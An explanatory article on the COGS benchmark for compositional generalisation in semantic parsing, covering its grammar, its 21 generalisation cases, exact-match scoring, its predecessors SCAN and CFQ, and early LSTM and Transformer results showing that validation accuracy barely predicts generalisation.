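# The COGS benchmark and why validation accuracy fails to predict compositional generalisation

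## Compositionality, semantic parsing and held-out validation

COGS is a synthetic dataset for testing whether a machine-learning model can interpret sentences that combine familiar parts in ways absent from its training data. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen (2020) introduced it in a paper also called *COGS*, short for a "compositional generalization challenge based on semantic interpretation". The model must translate each English sentence into a logical form, a formula that states what the sentence means. It is trained on about 24,000 pairs of sentences and logical forms, then tested on two sets. The first contains new sentences from the same generator. The second, the generalisation set, contains 21,000 sentences whose combinations of words and structures Kim and Linzen kept out of the training data.

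Models that get nearly every ordinary held-out sentence right have scored anywhere from under 20% to over 80% on the generalisation set. Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences, the usual check on a trained model, therefore barely predicts its generalisation score.

### Compositionality and systematicity

Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" without being taught it separately. The usual explanation is compositionality, defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) as the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Both sentences contain the same three words in the same subject-verb-object structure, and differ only in which name is the subject and which is the object. A speaker who knows the words and the rule for combining them can therefore understand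 both.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) based an argument about the mind on pairs of sentences like "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They called linguistic ability systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted this with memorising a phrase book, any part of which can be learned without the rest. A traveller could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. This would be a mystery if sentences had no parts in common, but it is what one would expect if they share constituents and each word contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs.

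Fodor and Pylyshyn then made the same argument about thoughts, and concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, the kind of neural network under discussion at the time. They granted that a network could implement a system with structured symbols, but objected that nothing about networks as such requires systematicity, since one could just as well build a network that handles "John loves the girl" and fails on "the girl loves John".

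The premises are open to dispute. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" violate the principle of compositionality, and its opponents also point to expressions whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting. Kim and Linzen generated the COGS sentences from a grammar whose rules fix each meaning, so the dataset is compositional by construction and these objections largely do not apply to it.

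The computer scientist Robert Hadley made systematicity testable. Under his 1994 definition, as restated in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* (Hadley and Hayward, 1995), a network has strong semantic systematicity if training enables it to assign the right meanings to new sentences, simple and embedded, that contain words in syntactic positions those words never occupied during training. Hadley had examined six networks and judged that probably none reached the strong forms of systematicity that humans display. Hadley and Hayward then built one that did, on a toy language with twelve nouns, eight of which appeared during training only as subjects or only as objects. But they had given it dedicated nodes for the roles of agent, action and patient, so it did not have to discover that such roles exist. COGS addresses whether a network without such provisions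 can achieve strong semantic systematicity from examples alone.

### Semantic parsing with sequence-to-sequence models

Semantic parsing is the task of translating a sentence into a logical form. In COGS, "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`. The variable `x_1` stands for an entity and `x_2` for an event, and their numbers are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero. The formula means that there is a cat and that it is the agent, or doer, of a smiling event. In the same notation, "John loved Mary" would be `love.agent(x_1, John) AND love.theme(x_1, Mary)`, where the theme is the person or thing the event is directed at. The formula for "Mary loved John" would be the same with the two names swapped.

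Some semantic parsers use hand-written rules and generalise compositionally by design. Kim and Linzen wanted to test models without that advantage, so they treated the task as turning one string into another. A sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder, which converts the input tokens into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time until it produces an end marker. Each choice of token depends on the input and the output so far. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more probable, without explicit grammatical information such as that "cat" is a noun or that a sentence has a subject.

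Kim and Linzen tested two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads tokens one at a time and carries forward an internal state, with learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A Transformer processes the input tokens together, using attention, a learned weighting of how much each token's representation draws on every other token's.

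### Training, validation and test sets

A network with millions of weights can memorise many of its training examples, so a high score on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for checking the model during development, and a test set for the final measurement. A Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Researchers can use the training set however they like, and they rank the models by their results on the test set.

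In the standard version, all the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). "Identically distributed" means the same random process produces every example, and "independent" means no example affects any other. Shuffling one large pool of sentences and splitting it comes close enough to this for most purposes.

A validation set then has two uses, the first of which is to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose the model would be right on a fraction *p* of all the sentences that the process could produce. Its score on *n* independent validation examples will be near *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a model with a true accuracy of 99% and 3,000 validation examples, the number in COGS, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the score is a very good estimate of *p*.

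Researchers also use validation data to choose between models. The candidates may differ in architecture, size or training settings, and researchers keep the one with the best validation score. That score will slightly overstate the model's performance, because the model was selected partly by luck, so the final figure should come from a test set that wasn't used to make the choice.

Early stopping is a special case of this kind of selection, in which the candidates are successive states of a single network. During training, a network may begin to fit accidents of the training examples, and its validation score then stalls or falls while its training score keeps rising. Researchers therefore measure the validation score at regular intervals and stop training after a set number of measurements, called the "patience", without improvement. Kim and Linzen measured the validation loss, which grows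 as the model gives the correct tokens less probability, every 500 training steps and stopped after five measurements without improvement. Early stopping also saves computing time, and it is so routine that papers often mention it only briefly.

Both uses of the validation set assume that later inputs will come from the same distribution. If they do, a high score now predicts a high score later, and the better of two models now will probably be the better one later. If they do not, neither inference is safe, because the score only estimates accuracy on the validation distribution. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) distinguishes the conventional IID split from a generalisation split, in which the test examples differ systematically from the training examples, for instance by being longer or by combining known rules in new ways.

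Researchers in the systematicity debate had met this difficulty long before. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, examined a network by St. John and McClelland that was trained on 1,750 sentences and then assigned the correct meaning to 97% of 250 new ones. The full set of 2,000 contained every combination of ten nouns and ten verbs, in active and passive forms, and the 250 were apparently a random sample. Any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The network could have missed a noun in, say, first position during training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely improbable. Since the network had almost certainly seen every word in every position, Hadley concluded that the 97% showed only what he called weak systematicity. A test of strong systematicity has to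 use training data that deliberately leaves some words out of some positions.

### SCAN and CFQ

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested compositional generalisation with SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words. The model translates each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes `JUMP JUMP` and "jump left" becomes `LTURN JUMP`. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, their best recurrent network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then made a harder split around the verb "jump". The training set included "jump" only as a command on its own, repeated so that it made up about a tenth of all presentations, along with the full range of longer commands for the other actions, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test set consisted of the longer commands with "jump", and the best network got 1.2% of them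 right.

Lake and Baroni also isolated "turn left" in the same way, and the best network scored 90.3%. This helps to explain the collapse, because the action `LTURN` appears in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas `JUMP` appears only in the output for "jump". Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set also helped, but gradually. The score was 38.3% with eight of them and 88.4% with 32, although a learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not have needed any.

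Lake and Baroni consider the objection that these results merely confirm a basic principle of statistical learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answer that people cope with such cases, and that the two sets look different only at the level of words. They are quite similar when described by rules such as "to translate *x* twice, translate *x* and then translate *x* again". That seems right, but the network receives words, not rules, and in the training data "jump" occurs only by itself. Russin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, trace the failure to such biases in the training set, which the networks memorised. Bastings and colleagues (2018), including Baroni, one of SCAN's two creators, argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for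 strong generalisation.

Kim and Linzen designed COGS to cover more of natural language than SCAN does. It has a wide range of sentence types, and its outputs are modelled on the formulas that linguists use to represent meaning. SCAN's commands cover only a small part of English grammar, so they cannot test, for example, whether a model that has seen a verb only in the active voice can interpret it in the passive. Kim and Linzen therefore doubted that progress on SCAN would carry over to real sentences. The doubt was reasonable, because although some later methods reached 100% on SCAN by adding symbolic components, Csordás and colleagues note that solutions inspired by SCAN had brought only limited gains on other datasets.

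The other predecessor is CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which Keysers, Schärli and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). It contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a query to the Freebase database. Lake and Baroni had picked a word to hold out, whereas Keysers and colleagues wanted to measure how compositionally demanding a split is. They call the rules that generate a question its atoms, and the ways in which those rules combine its compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound. A good split keeps the frequencies of atoms nearly equal in training and test data while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

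To measure the difference, they use the Chernoff coefficient, `C = Σ p^α · q^(1−α)`, summed over all items, where *p* is an item's share of the training data and *q* is its share of the test data. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they have no item in common, and the divergence is 1 − C. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the training and test shares alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1. Raising a training share to such a small power pushes any value above zero towards 1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. For example, if two items have shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in the test, the divergence is 0.40 with the atom setting and about 0.15 with the compound setting.

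Keysers and colleagues held atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised compound divergence to about 0.7, the highest they could reach. Accuracy dropped steadily as compound divergence rose. Three architectures that scored between 97% and 99% on a random split scored between 15% and 19% at the highest divergence. Compound divergence also predicted accuracy far better than the difference in length between training and test examples did, with R² values of 0.81 to 0.88 against 0.11 to 0.22.

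They also built validation sets that matched their difficult test sets, but advised against using them to choose a model's settings and tuned on a random split instead. They argued that tuning on the matched sets would leak information about the test, and that the score would then reflect how well an architecture can be tuned to one known kind of novelty. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to predict behaviour on unknown inputs, but it leaves the choice of settings to a split on which every architecture they tried scored above 95%. COGS also came with only an in-distribution validation set.

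Kim and Linzen wanted COGS to give a clearer account than CFQ of what is new in the test. COGS uses statements, while CFQ uses questions. More importantly, an algorithm that maximises divergence may produce a split with no principled linguistic difference between its two sides, so a low score does not show which generalisation failed. In COGS each gap has a description, such as "this noun has appeared only as a subject", and the combinations under test never occur in training. However, Kim and Linzen did not try to match word frequencies between the training and generalisation sets, whereas CFQ controls these through atom divergence. A model that fails on a noun in a new position may therefore be failing partly because it has hardly seen the noun.

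## How COGS is built

Kim and Linzen wrote the rules that generate every COGS sentence, so they can state exactly what the training data leave out. The rules also guarantee examples of constructions too rare to appear reliably in collected text. A program samples sentences from a grammar and derives a logical form for each. Kim and Linzen divided these pairs into training, validation and test sets, then added 155 special examples to the training set only. They generated the generalisation set from separate grammars.

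### The grammar

The rules form a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds a sentence by rewriting symbols until only words remain. For example, the symbol for a sentence might become a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and the noun phrase might become "the" followed by a noun. Where several rules could apply, the program picks one at random, with fixed probabilities.

Kim and Linzen gave most sentence frames a probability of about 5%. A transitive verb with a subject and an object is one such frame, and a passive verb with a "by" phrase is another. Frames with an embedded clause, as in "Emma said that the cat danced", got about 8%, to match their share of natural text. They cite an analysis of five English corpora by Roland and colleagues, in which the sentence types that the grammar covers make up 70–80% of sentences. Real sentences of those types are far more varied, however,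 since COGS has no adjectives or relative clauses.

The vocabulary consists of 403 common nouns, 100 first names and 113 verbs, plus function words such as "the" and "that". The common nouns come from an inventory of young children's vocabulary and from the British National Corpus, and the names come from a list of popular American baby names. Within each class of nouns or verbs, a word's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth word is a tenth as likely as the first. Kim and Linzen chose this distribution so that at least the most common words in each class would appear in every pattern that allows them. A model can learn from those words that the same noun can be a subject or an object.

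Animacy is the only restriction the grammar places on which words go together. "Smile" needs an animate subject, but people in COGS can eat things that are not food. Kim and Linzen did not expect such implausible sentences to cause problems for a model trained only on COGS, though they might for one already trained on real text.

The symbols in the grammar are much more specific than "noun phrase". Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, give the example `NP_animate_dobj_noPP`, which stands for an animate noun phrase used as a direct object with no PP modifier. Symbols this specific make it easy to allow PP modifiers on objects while ruling them out on subjects, as the training grammar does.

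### The training set and its additions

The program sampled 30,000 distinct sentences, leaving out any that repeated a noun, such as "The cat saw a cat". Kim and Linzen put 24,000 of them in the training set, 3,000 in the validation set and 3,000 in the test set. All three sets therefore come from the same distribution.

They then added 140 single words, 80 verbs and 60 nouns, to the training set, with the word as input and its meaning as output. For a name, the output is the name itself. A common noun such as "shark" has the output `LAMBDA a. shark(a)`, where `LAMBDA` introduces a slot for the thing that is a shark. A verb has more slots, so the output for "like" is `LAMBDA a. LAMBDA b. LAMBDA e. like.agent(e, b) AND like.theme(e, a)`. Here `a` is the person or thing liked, `b` is the one who likes it, and `e` is the event. The entry for a verb therefore also includes the roles that go with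 it.

Kim and Linzen last added 15 exposure examples, each introducing one word whose other uses appear only in the generalisation set. They picked five common nouns, three names and seven verbs at random. "Hedgehog", for instance, occurs in exactly one training sentence, as Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) note in *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, and is the subject of that sentence. Twelve of the 15 words appear in a sentence in training, while "shark", "Paula" and "crawl" appear only in isolation. The additions bring the training set to 24,000 + 140 + 15 = 24,155 examples.

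The 30,000 sampled sentences must exclude these 15 words, since otherwise the words would appear more than once in training. The validation set therefore also excludes them, so a model's validation score cannot depend on how well it handles them.

Kim and Linzen also made a larger training set with 100 exposure examples for each word. Weißenhorn and colleagues give its size as 39,500 examples, which equals 24,000 + 100 × 155, so the larger set seems to contain a hundred times as many examples of isolated word meanings too.

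For the generalisation set, Kim and Linzen wrote a separate grammar for each of 21 cases and sampled 1,000 examples from each, 21,000 in total. The grammar for the "hedgehog" case, for example, always puts "hedgehog" in object position. All 21 cases share one training set, so a single trained model has to make all the generalisations. In SCAN, each of the harder splits has its own training set.

### From a sentence to its logical form

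In COGS, the logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" starts with `*cake(x_4);`. Three terms joined by `AND` follow it: `hedgehog(x_1)`, `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` and `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)`.

| Position | Word | Contribution to the logical form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | nothing; the noun simply gets no asterisk |
| 1 | hedgehog | `hedgehog(x_1)` |
| 2 | ate | `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` and `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` |
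| 3 | the | the asterisk before `cake` |
| 4 | cake | `cake(x_4)` |
| 5 | . | nothing |

Long sentences need many variables, so Kim and Linzen numbered them by word position to avoid choosing arbitrary names such as *x*, *y* and *z*. In "The cat liked that the dog saw the mouse", the variables are `x_1`, `x_2`, `x_5`, `x_6` and `x_8`, one for each noun and verb. First names need no variable. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) explains that the formula leaves "there is" implicit, so `hedgehog(x_1)` means "there is a hedgehog".

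The labels after the dot are thematic roles. Besides agent and theme, the main one is recipient, for someone who is given or sent something. Roles depend on meaning, not word order. In "A muffin was blessed", the muffin is the grammatical subject, but its role is theme because it is the thing being blessed, so the formula is `muffin(x_1) AND bless.theme(x_3, x_1)`.

One participant can also have roles in two events. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), who extended COGS with more structural cases in *SLOG*, give the example "A cat wanted to sleep":

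`cat(x_1) AND want.agent(x_2, x_1) AND want.xcomp(x_2, x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4, x_1)`

The label `xcomp` links the wanting to the sleeping, and the repeated `x_1` means that the cat that wants is also the one that would sleep. Prepositional phrases that modify nouns are labelled too, so "the cake on the plate" yields a term of the form `cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`. When several of these phrases follow one another, each modifies the noun just before it. In "the ball in the bottle on the table", for example, the bottle is on the table.

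The asterisk marks a definite noun, one with "the". In the semantic theory behind the notation, "the cake" picks out a particular thing, while `hedgehog(x_1)` is a statement that can be true or false. `AND` can join only statements, so Kim and Linzen put the definite nouns at the front, separated by semicolons from the rest. They sorted the remaining terms by variable number. As a result, a small change to the sentence can rearrange the formula. If only the articles change, giving "The hedgehog ate a cake", both nouns move and the logical form becomes `*hedgehog(x_1); eat.agent(x_2, x_1) AND eat.theme(x_2, x_4) AND cake(x_4)`.

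### Exact match

A model must write the whole logical form as one string. Scoring is by exact match, so an output with a single wrong digit gets the same score as an empty one. Kim and Linzen report that an LSTM translated "A rose was blessed by the baby" correctly except that it wrote `*baby(x_5)` instead of `*baby(x_6)`, using the position of "the" rather than that of "baby".

The outputs are also longer than they look, because the data files separate every symbol with a space. Wu and colleagues point out that a variable such as `x_4` consists of three tokens, "x", "_" and "4". The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" has 40 tokens, while the sentence has six, counting the full stop.

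Exact-match scoring makes long outputs hard to get right. Suppose a model got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole 40-token formula right 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), the longest training output (153 tokens) 21% of the time, and the longest reference output in the depth cases (480 tokens) less than 1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a model can have a low exact-match score on long sentences even if its outputs are mostly correct.

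The rule is simple to apply and rarely accepts an output with the wrong meaning. But Li and colleagues observe that it rejects some correct outputs, since reordering the terms or consistently renaming the variables doesn't change the meaning.

### The 21 generalisation cases

Kim and Linzen sorted the cases into five groups. The examples below are theirs, and some are simplified versions of sentences in the dataset.

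| Group | Case | Training example | Generalisation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New role | Subject to object, common noun | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| New role | Subject to object, name | Lina gave the cake to Olivia. | A hero shortened Lina. |
| New role | Object to subject, common noun | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. |
| New role | Object to subject, name | The creature grew Charlie. | Charlie worshipped the cake. |
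| New role | Isolated word to subject, common noun | shark | A shark examined the child. |
| New role | Isolated word to subject, name | Paula | Paula sketched William. |
| New role | Isolated word to object, common noun | shark | A chief heard the shark. |
| New role | Isolated word to object, name | Paula | The child helped Paula. |
| New role | Isolated verb to infinitive | crawl | A baby planned to crawl. |
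| Modifier (structural) | PP modifier on object to PP modifier on subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Depth (structural) | Deeper sentential complements | Depth 2: Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | The same sentence with "Lucas saw that" before "the cat danced" (depth 3). |
| Depth (structural) | Deeper PP nesting | Depth 2: Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | The same sentence with "on the floor" at the end (depth 3). |
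| Alternation | Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Alternation | Passive to active | The book was squeezed. | The girl squeezed the strawberry. |
| Alternation | Omitted object to stated object | Emily baked. | The giraffe baked a cake. |
| Alternation | Intransitive to transitive | The glass shattered. | Liam shattered the jigsaw. |
| Alternation | Double object to "to" phrase | The girl teleported Liam the cookie. | Benjamin teleported the cake to Isabella. |
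| Alternation | "To" phrase to double object | Jane shipped the cake to John. | Jane shipped John the cake. |
| Verb class | Agent to subject of "freeze"-type verb | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
| Verb class | Theme to subject of verb with omitted object | The hippo decomposed. | The hippo painted. |
| Verb class | Theme to subject of "giggle"-type verb | The hippo decomposed. | The hippo giggled. |

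In the new-role group, a word fills a position where the model has never seen it. The generalisation sentences include embedded clauses, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog", because Hadley's definition of strong systematicity requires success on these as well as on simple sentences. Children learn to use words in new roles early. Kim and Linzen cite a study by Tomasello and Olguin in which children under two used newly learned nouns in roles where they had not heard them.

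The alternation group concerns verbs that occur in two related patterns. If someone tells you that "I floosed the cat" means "I fed the cat twice", you will understand "The cat was floosed". In COGS, the model sees a verb such as "bless" in one pattern during training and has to interpret it in the other. Kim and Linzen used alternations that people had extended to invented verbs in experiments. Most of the studies they cite tested young children, who may already have heard a real verb in both patterns but could not have heard an invented one.

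In the verb-class cases, word order does not reveal the subject's role. "The lake froze" and "The dog smiled" have the same structure, but the lake is a theme because it undergoes the freezing, while the dog is an agent because it does the smiling. A model that has seen "cobra" only as the agent of "helped" has to make it the theme of "froze". It can infer the role from the verb, since verbs like "freeze" appear in training with other nouns. The original generalisation set wrongly marked the subjects of such verbs as agents in 50 logical forms, all in the subject-modifier case. Kim and Linzen corrected these errors in September 2022.

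### Lexical and structural generalisation

Eighteen of the 21 cases require lexical generalisation, in which a test sentence combines a word and a structure that both occur in training, but never together. These 18 cases make up the new-role, alternation and verb-class groups. The 15 exposure words cover all 18 because "shark", "Paula" and "hippo" are each used in two cases.

The other three cases require structural generalisation. The sentence has a new structure, although every word in it may be familiar from many training sentences. In one case, a prepositional phrase modifies the subject. In the other two, sentential complements (clauses introduced by "that") or prepositional phrases are nested more deeply than in training. These cases don't use exposure examples because they don't test particular words.

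Yao and Koller describe lexical generalisation as "smart template filling". To interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog", a model can use what it has learned from other sentences of the form "The … liked the …", whose logical forms all follow this pattern:

`*___(x_1); *___(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

The model only has to put `baby` and `hedgehog` in the blanks, rather than build a new formula. It must still learn from one example that "hedgehog" is a noun like any other.

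During training, the model sees phrases like "the cake on the table" only as objects, after the verb. The test sentence "The cake on the table burned" uses one as the subject. In the correct formula, `*cake(x_1)` and `*table(x_4)` stand for the two nouns, `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` for the modifier, and `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` for the verb. The model therefore has to link "burned" to "cake", four positions back, rather than to the nearer noun "table". A learner with the general rule that a noun phrase may consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase would have no difficulty, while one whose rule covers only object noun phrases would fail despite doing equally well on the training data. Kim and Linzen argue that children learn the general rule without hearing modifiers in every position. They concede that their version may be harder than the child's task, since the training data contain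 no modified subjects at all.

In the depth cases, depth is the number of nested prepositional phrases or "that" clauses. The training data contain depths from 0 to 2, and the generalisation set contains depths from 3 to 12. Weißenhorn and colleagues note that the validation and test sets also stop at two nested prepositional phrases.

COGS includes sentences with twelve nested phrases, although Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people can understand three to five levels of this kind of nesting and that deeper nesting is rare in real text. They defend the greater depths with Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory. On this view, a sentence with twelve levels is still grammatical English, and people struggle with it only because they run out of memory. Kim and Linzen argue that the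 models do not share those limits, so the models' failures show that they have learned something other than the grammar.

However, a model may also fail at great depth because the outputs are long. Outputs in the depth cases run to 480 tokens, over three times the longest training output, and a model might have learned to nest phrases without being able to write such long formulas. The modifier case largely avoids this problem because, as Yao and Koller point out, its sentences are no longer than those in training. It is therefore the cleaner test of whether a model can interpret a new structure.

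### What the overall score can hide

All 21 cases have 1,000 examples, so the overall generalisation score is the plain average of the 21 case scores. Let *L* be a model's average accuracy on the 18 lexical cases and *S* its average accuracy on the three structural ones. Then:

score = (18*L* + 3*S*) / 21 = (6*L* + *S*) / 7

A model that gets every lexical example right and every structural example wrong (*L* = 1, *S* = 0) scores 18/21, or about 86%.

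Very different models can therefore get the same overall score. A model that scores 80% could have 93% accuracy on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones, or 77% on the lexical cases and 100% on the structural ones. A model must get some structural examples right to score above 86%, but even at 90% its structural accuracy could be as low as 30%.

Li and colleagues warn that this imbalance can make models look better at compositional generalisation than they are. Several models have scored above 80% overall while failing almost all the structural examples. Kim and Linzen encourage researchers to report results for each case as well as the average.

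The cases have equal weight because Kim and Linzen sampled 1,000 examples for each, not because the constructions are equally common in English or equally important. The weight of each group therefore depends on how many cases they distinguished within it. If they had counted common nouns and names together, for example, the new-role group would have had five cases instead of nine, and a purely lexical learner could have scored at most 14/17, or 82%.

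### One exposure, and no exceptions

Kim and Linzen gave the model a single exposure example per word because people need very little evidence to use a new word. They cite an experiment by Brooks and Tomasello in which children aged two years and eleven months produced passives of an invented verb they had heard only in the active. They also cite work by Borovsky and colleagues suggesting that people can learn a word's meaning from a single encounter in context.

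These findings only partly support the design. The children in the passive experiment had heard the verb used in eight different ways, while a COGS model gets one example. The children also knew a good deal of English, whereas Kim and Linzen's models started from random weights and learned only from the training set. The larger training set, with 100 exposures per word, is therefore useful. If a model improves when it has more examples of a word, its trouble with the word was at least partly due to too few exposures.

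COGS also does not test whether models learn where these patterns stop applying. Most speakers accept "Emma donated the book to the museum" but reject "Emma donated the museum the book", even though "give" allows both orders. Linguists have long asked how children learn such exceptions when they hear only what people do say. Kim and Linzen chose to test only whether models generalise, so they included only verbs that alternate. They explained that testing the limits would require a detailed account of what governs each pattern. For instance, the choice between "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary" depends partly on whether the things involved are animate and definite.

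A model that applied every alternation to every verb would therefore lose no marks on the alternation cases. The verb-class cases do penalise one form of overgeneralisation, since a model that treats every subject as an agent will misinterpret "The cobra froze". But no COGS example tests whether a model can recognise that a sentence is unacceptable, so a perfect score would not show whether the model had learned that "donate" differs from "give".

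## What the first experiments found

In 2020, Kim and Linzen tested three small models on COGS to find out whether standard neural networks can make the generalisations in the dataset, and whether architecture matters when the networks are about the same size. The models were a Transformer with 9.5 million weights, an LSTM with 11 million that read each sentence from left to right, and a bidirectional LSTM with 10 million that read it in both directions. Kim and Linzen trained each model from scratch five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

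| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation accuracy | Standard deviation of generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 96% | 35% | 6 points |
| One-directional LSTM | 99% | 99% | 32% | 6 points |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 99% | 99% | 16% | 8 points |

On new sentences from the training distribution, every model was nearly perfect, and runs with different seeds differed by at most about one percentage point. On the generalisation set, all three models did badly and the runs varied much more. Validation scores did not predict which model would generalise best. The two LSTMs tied at 99%, yet one scored twice as high as the other on the generalisation set, and the Transformer had the lowest validation score but the highest generalisation score.

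Five runs per model are too few to rank the top two, the Transformer and the one-directional LSTM. Their three-point difference has a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be chance. Kim and Linzen also treated them as roughly equal. The bidirectional LSTM scored 16 points below the one-directional LSTM, a gap of more than three standard errors, so it was probably worse under this training procedure.

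### Scores by case

The averages combine cases where a model was nearly always right with cases where it got nothing right. The table shows some of these cases, again averaged over five runs.

| Case | Transformer | One-directional LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 99% | 48% | 45% |
| Passive to active | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| "To" phrase to double object | 58% | 79% | 7% |
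| Theme to subject of "giggle"-type verb | 50% | 87% | 74% |
| Object to subject, common noun | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| Object to subject, name | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Subject to object, common noun | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| Isolated word to subject, common noun | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Isolated word to object, name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PP modifier on object to PP modifier on subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper sentential complements | 0% | 0% | 0% |
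| Deeper PP nesting | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Across the 18 lexical cases, the Transformer averaged 41% accuracy, the one-directional LSTM 37% and the bidirectional LSTM 19%. All the models averaged below 1% on the three structural cases. Kim and Linzen concluded that new structures are harder for these models than new combinations of a word and a known structure.

The lexical cases were easier than the structural ones on average, but some were almost as hard. In five of them, the model has seen a word such as "shark" or "crawl" only in isolation, as a single vocabulary entry, and must then use it in a sentence. Each of the three models averaged about 5% or 6% on these cases.

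The Transformer and the one-directional LSTM also had different strengths, despite their similar overall scores. The Transformer was better at putting words in new roles, averaging 24% on those nine cases against the LSTM's 12%. The LSTM was better on the three verb-class cases, with 77% against the Transformer's 55%.

In most cases, the score depended heavily on the random seed. Apart from cases where every run scored close to zero, the main exception was the Transformer's result on turning actives into passives, where all five runs came close to 100%. Kim and Linzen suggest that the training data may make this case unusually easy. The formula for "The book was seen" is `*book(x_1); see.theme(x_3, x_1)`, and "The book was seen by Emma" has the same formula with `AND see.agent(x_3, Emma)` added at the end. Sentences with a "by" phrase therefore also train the model to write the shorter formula.

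Names were harder than common nouns, even though they require a simpler output. To interpret "Charlie" as a subject, the model only has to write `Charlie` in the agent slot, whereas "cockroach" requires its own term, `cockroach(x_1)`, as well as the right variable in the agent slot. The Transformer scored 45% on moving a name from object to subject and 87% on doing the same with a common noun. Kim and Linzen had no definite explanation, but pointed out that the dataset contains more distinct common nouns than names, and that common nouns occur more often overall. They compared the result to SCAN, where networks handled "turn left" far better than "jump" although both splits require the same kind of generalisation.

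### How the models failed

Kim and Linzen looked most closely at the errors in the two depth cases. In 90.3% of them, the model ended its output too early. In another 3%, the output exceeded 1,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the longest correct answer. The few successes all came from prepositional phrases nested three deep, the smallest depth absent from training. None of those outputs was longer than 120 tokens, which is within the range seen in training.

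The models may have failed on deeper sentences because these need more variables. Two more "that" clauses, for instance, can add four, some with higher numbers than the models are used to writing. If unfamiliar numbers were the only problem, many outputs should have had the right form with the wrong numbers, but only 0.5% of the depth errors were of this kind. This is good evidence that the models had another problem too. Unfamiliar numbers may still be a problem, since an output that stops early may end before the model has to write one.

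Length is harder to rule out. Even on the ordinary test set, the outputs that the models got right averaged 43 tokens and those they got wrong averaged 83. On test examples with more than 95 output tokens, the LSTMs scored 68% and the Transformers 13%. Scores on deeper PP nesting were lower still, at 2% for the one-directional LSTM and close to zero for the other two models, so Kim and Linzen conclude that depth adds difficulty beyond that of length.

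The comparison is fairly persuasive for the LSTMs but weak for the Transformer, which failed on most long outputs even without new depth. It is also uneven, because the deepest sentences need outputs far longer than any in training, while the long test examples do not. Wu and colleagues later found that output length and variable names both contributed to the depth failures.

Outside the depth cases, the most common mistake was to produce a formula with the right structure but translate a single word wrongly. Given "A shark burned Sophia", for example, a model might write `director(x_1)` instead of `shark(x_1)`. Kim (2021) counted these errors in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, a dissertation that extends the COGS work. The Transformer made them on 17% of all generalisation examples, the one-directional LSTM on 43% and the bidirectional LSTM on 56%.

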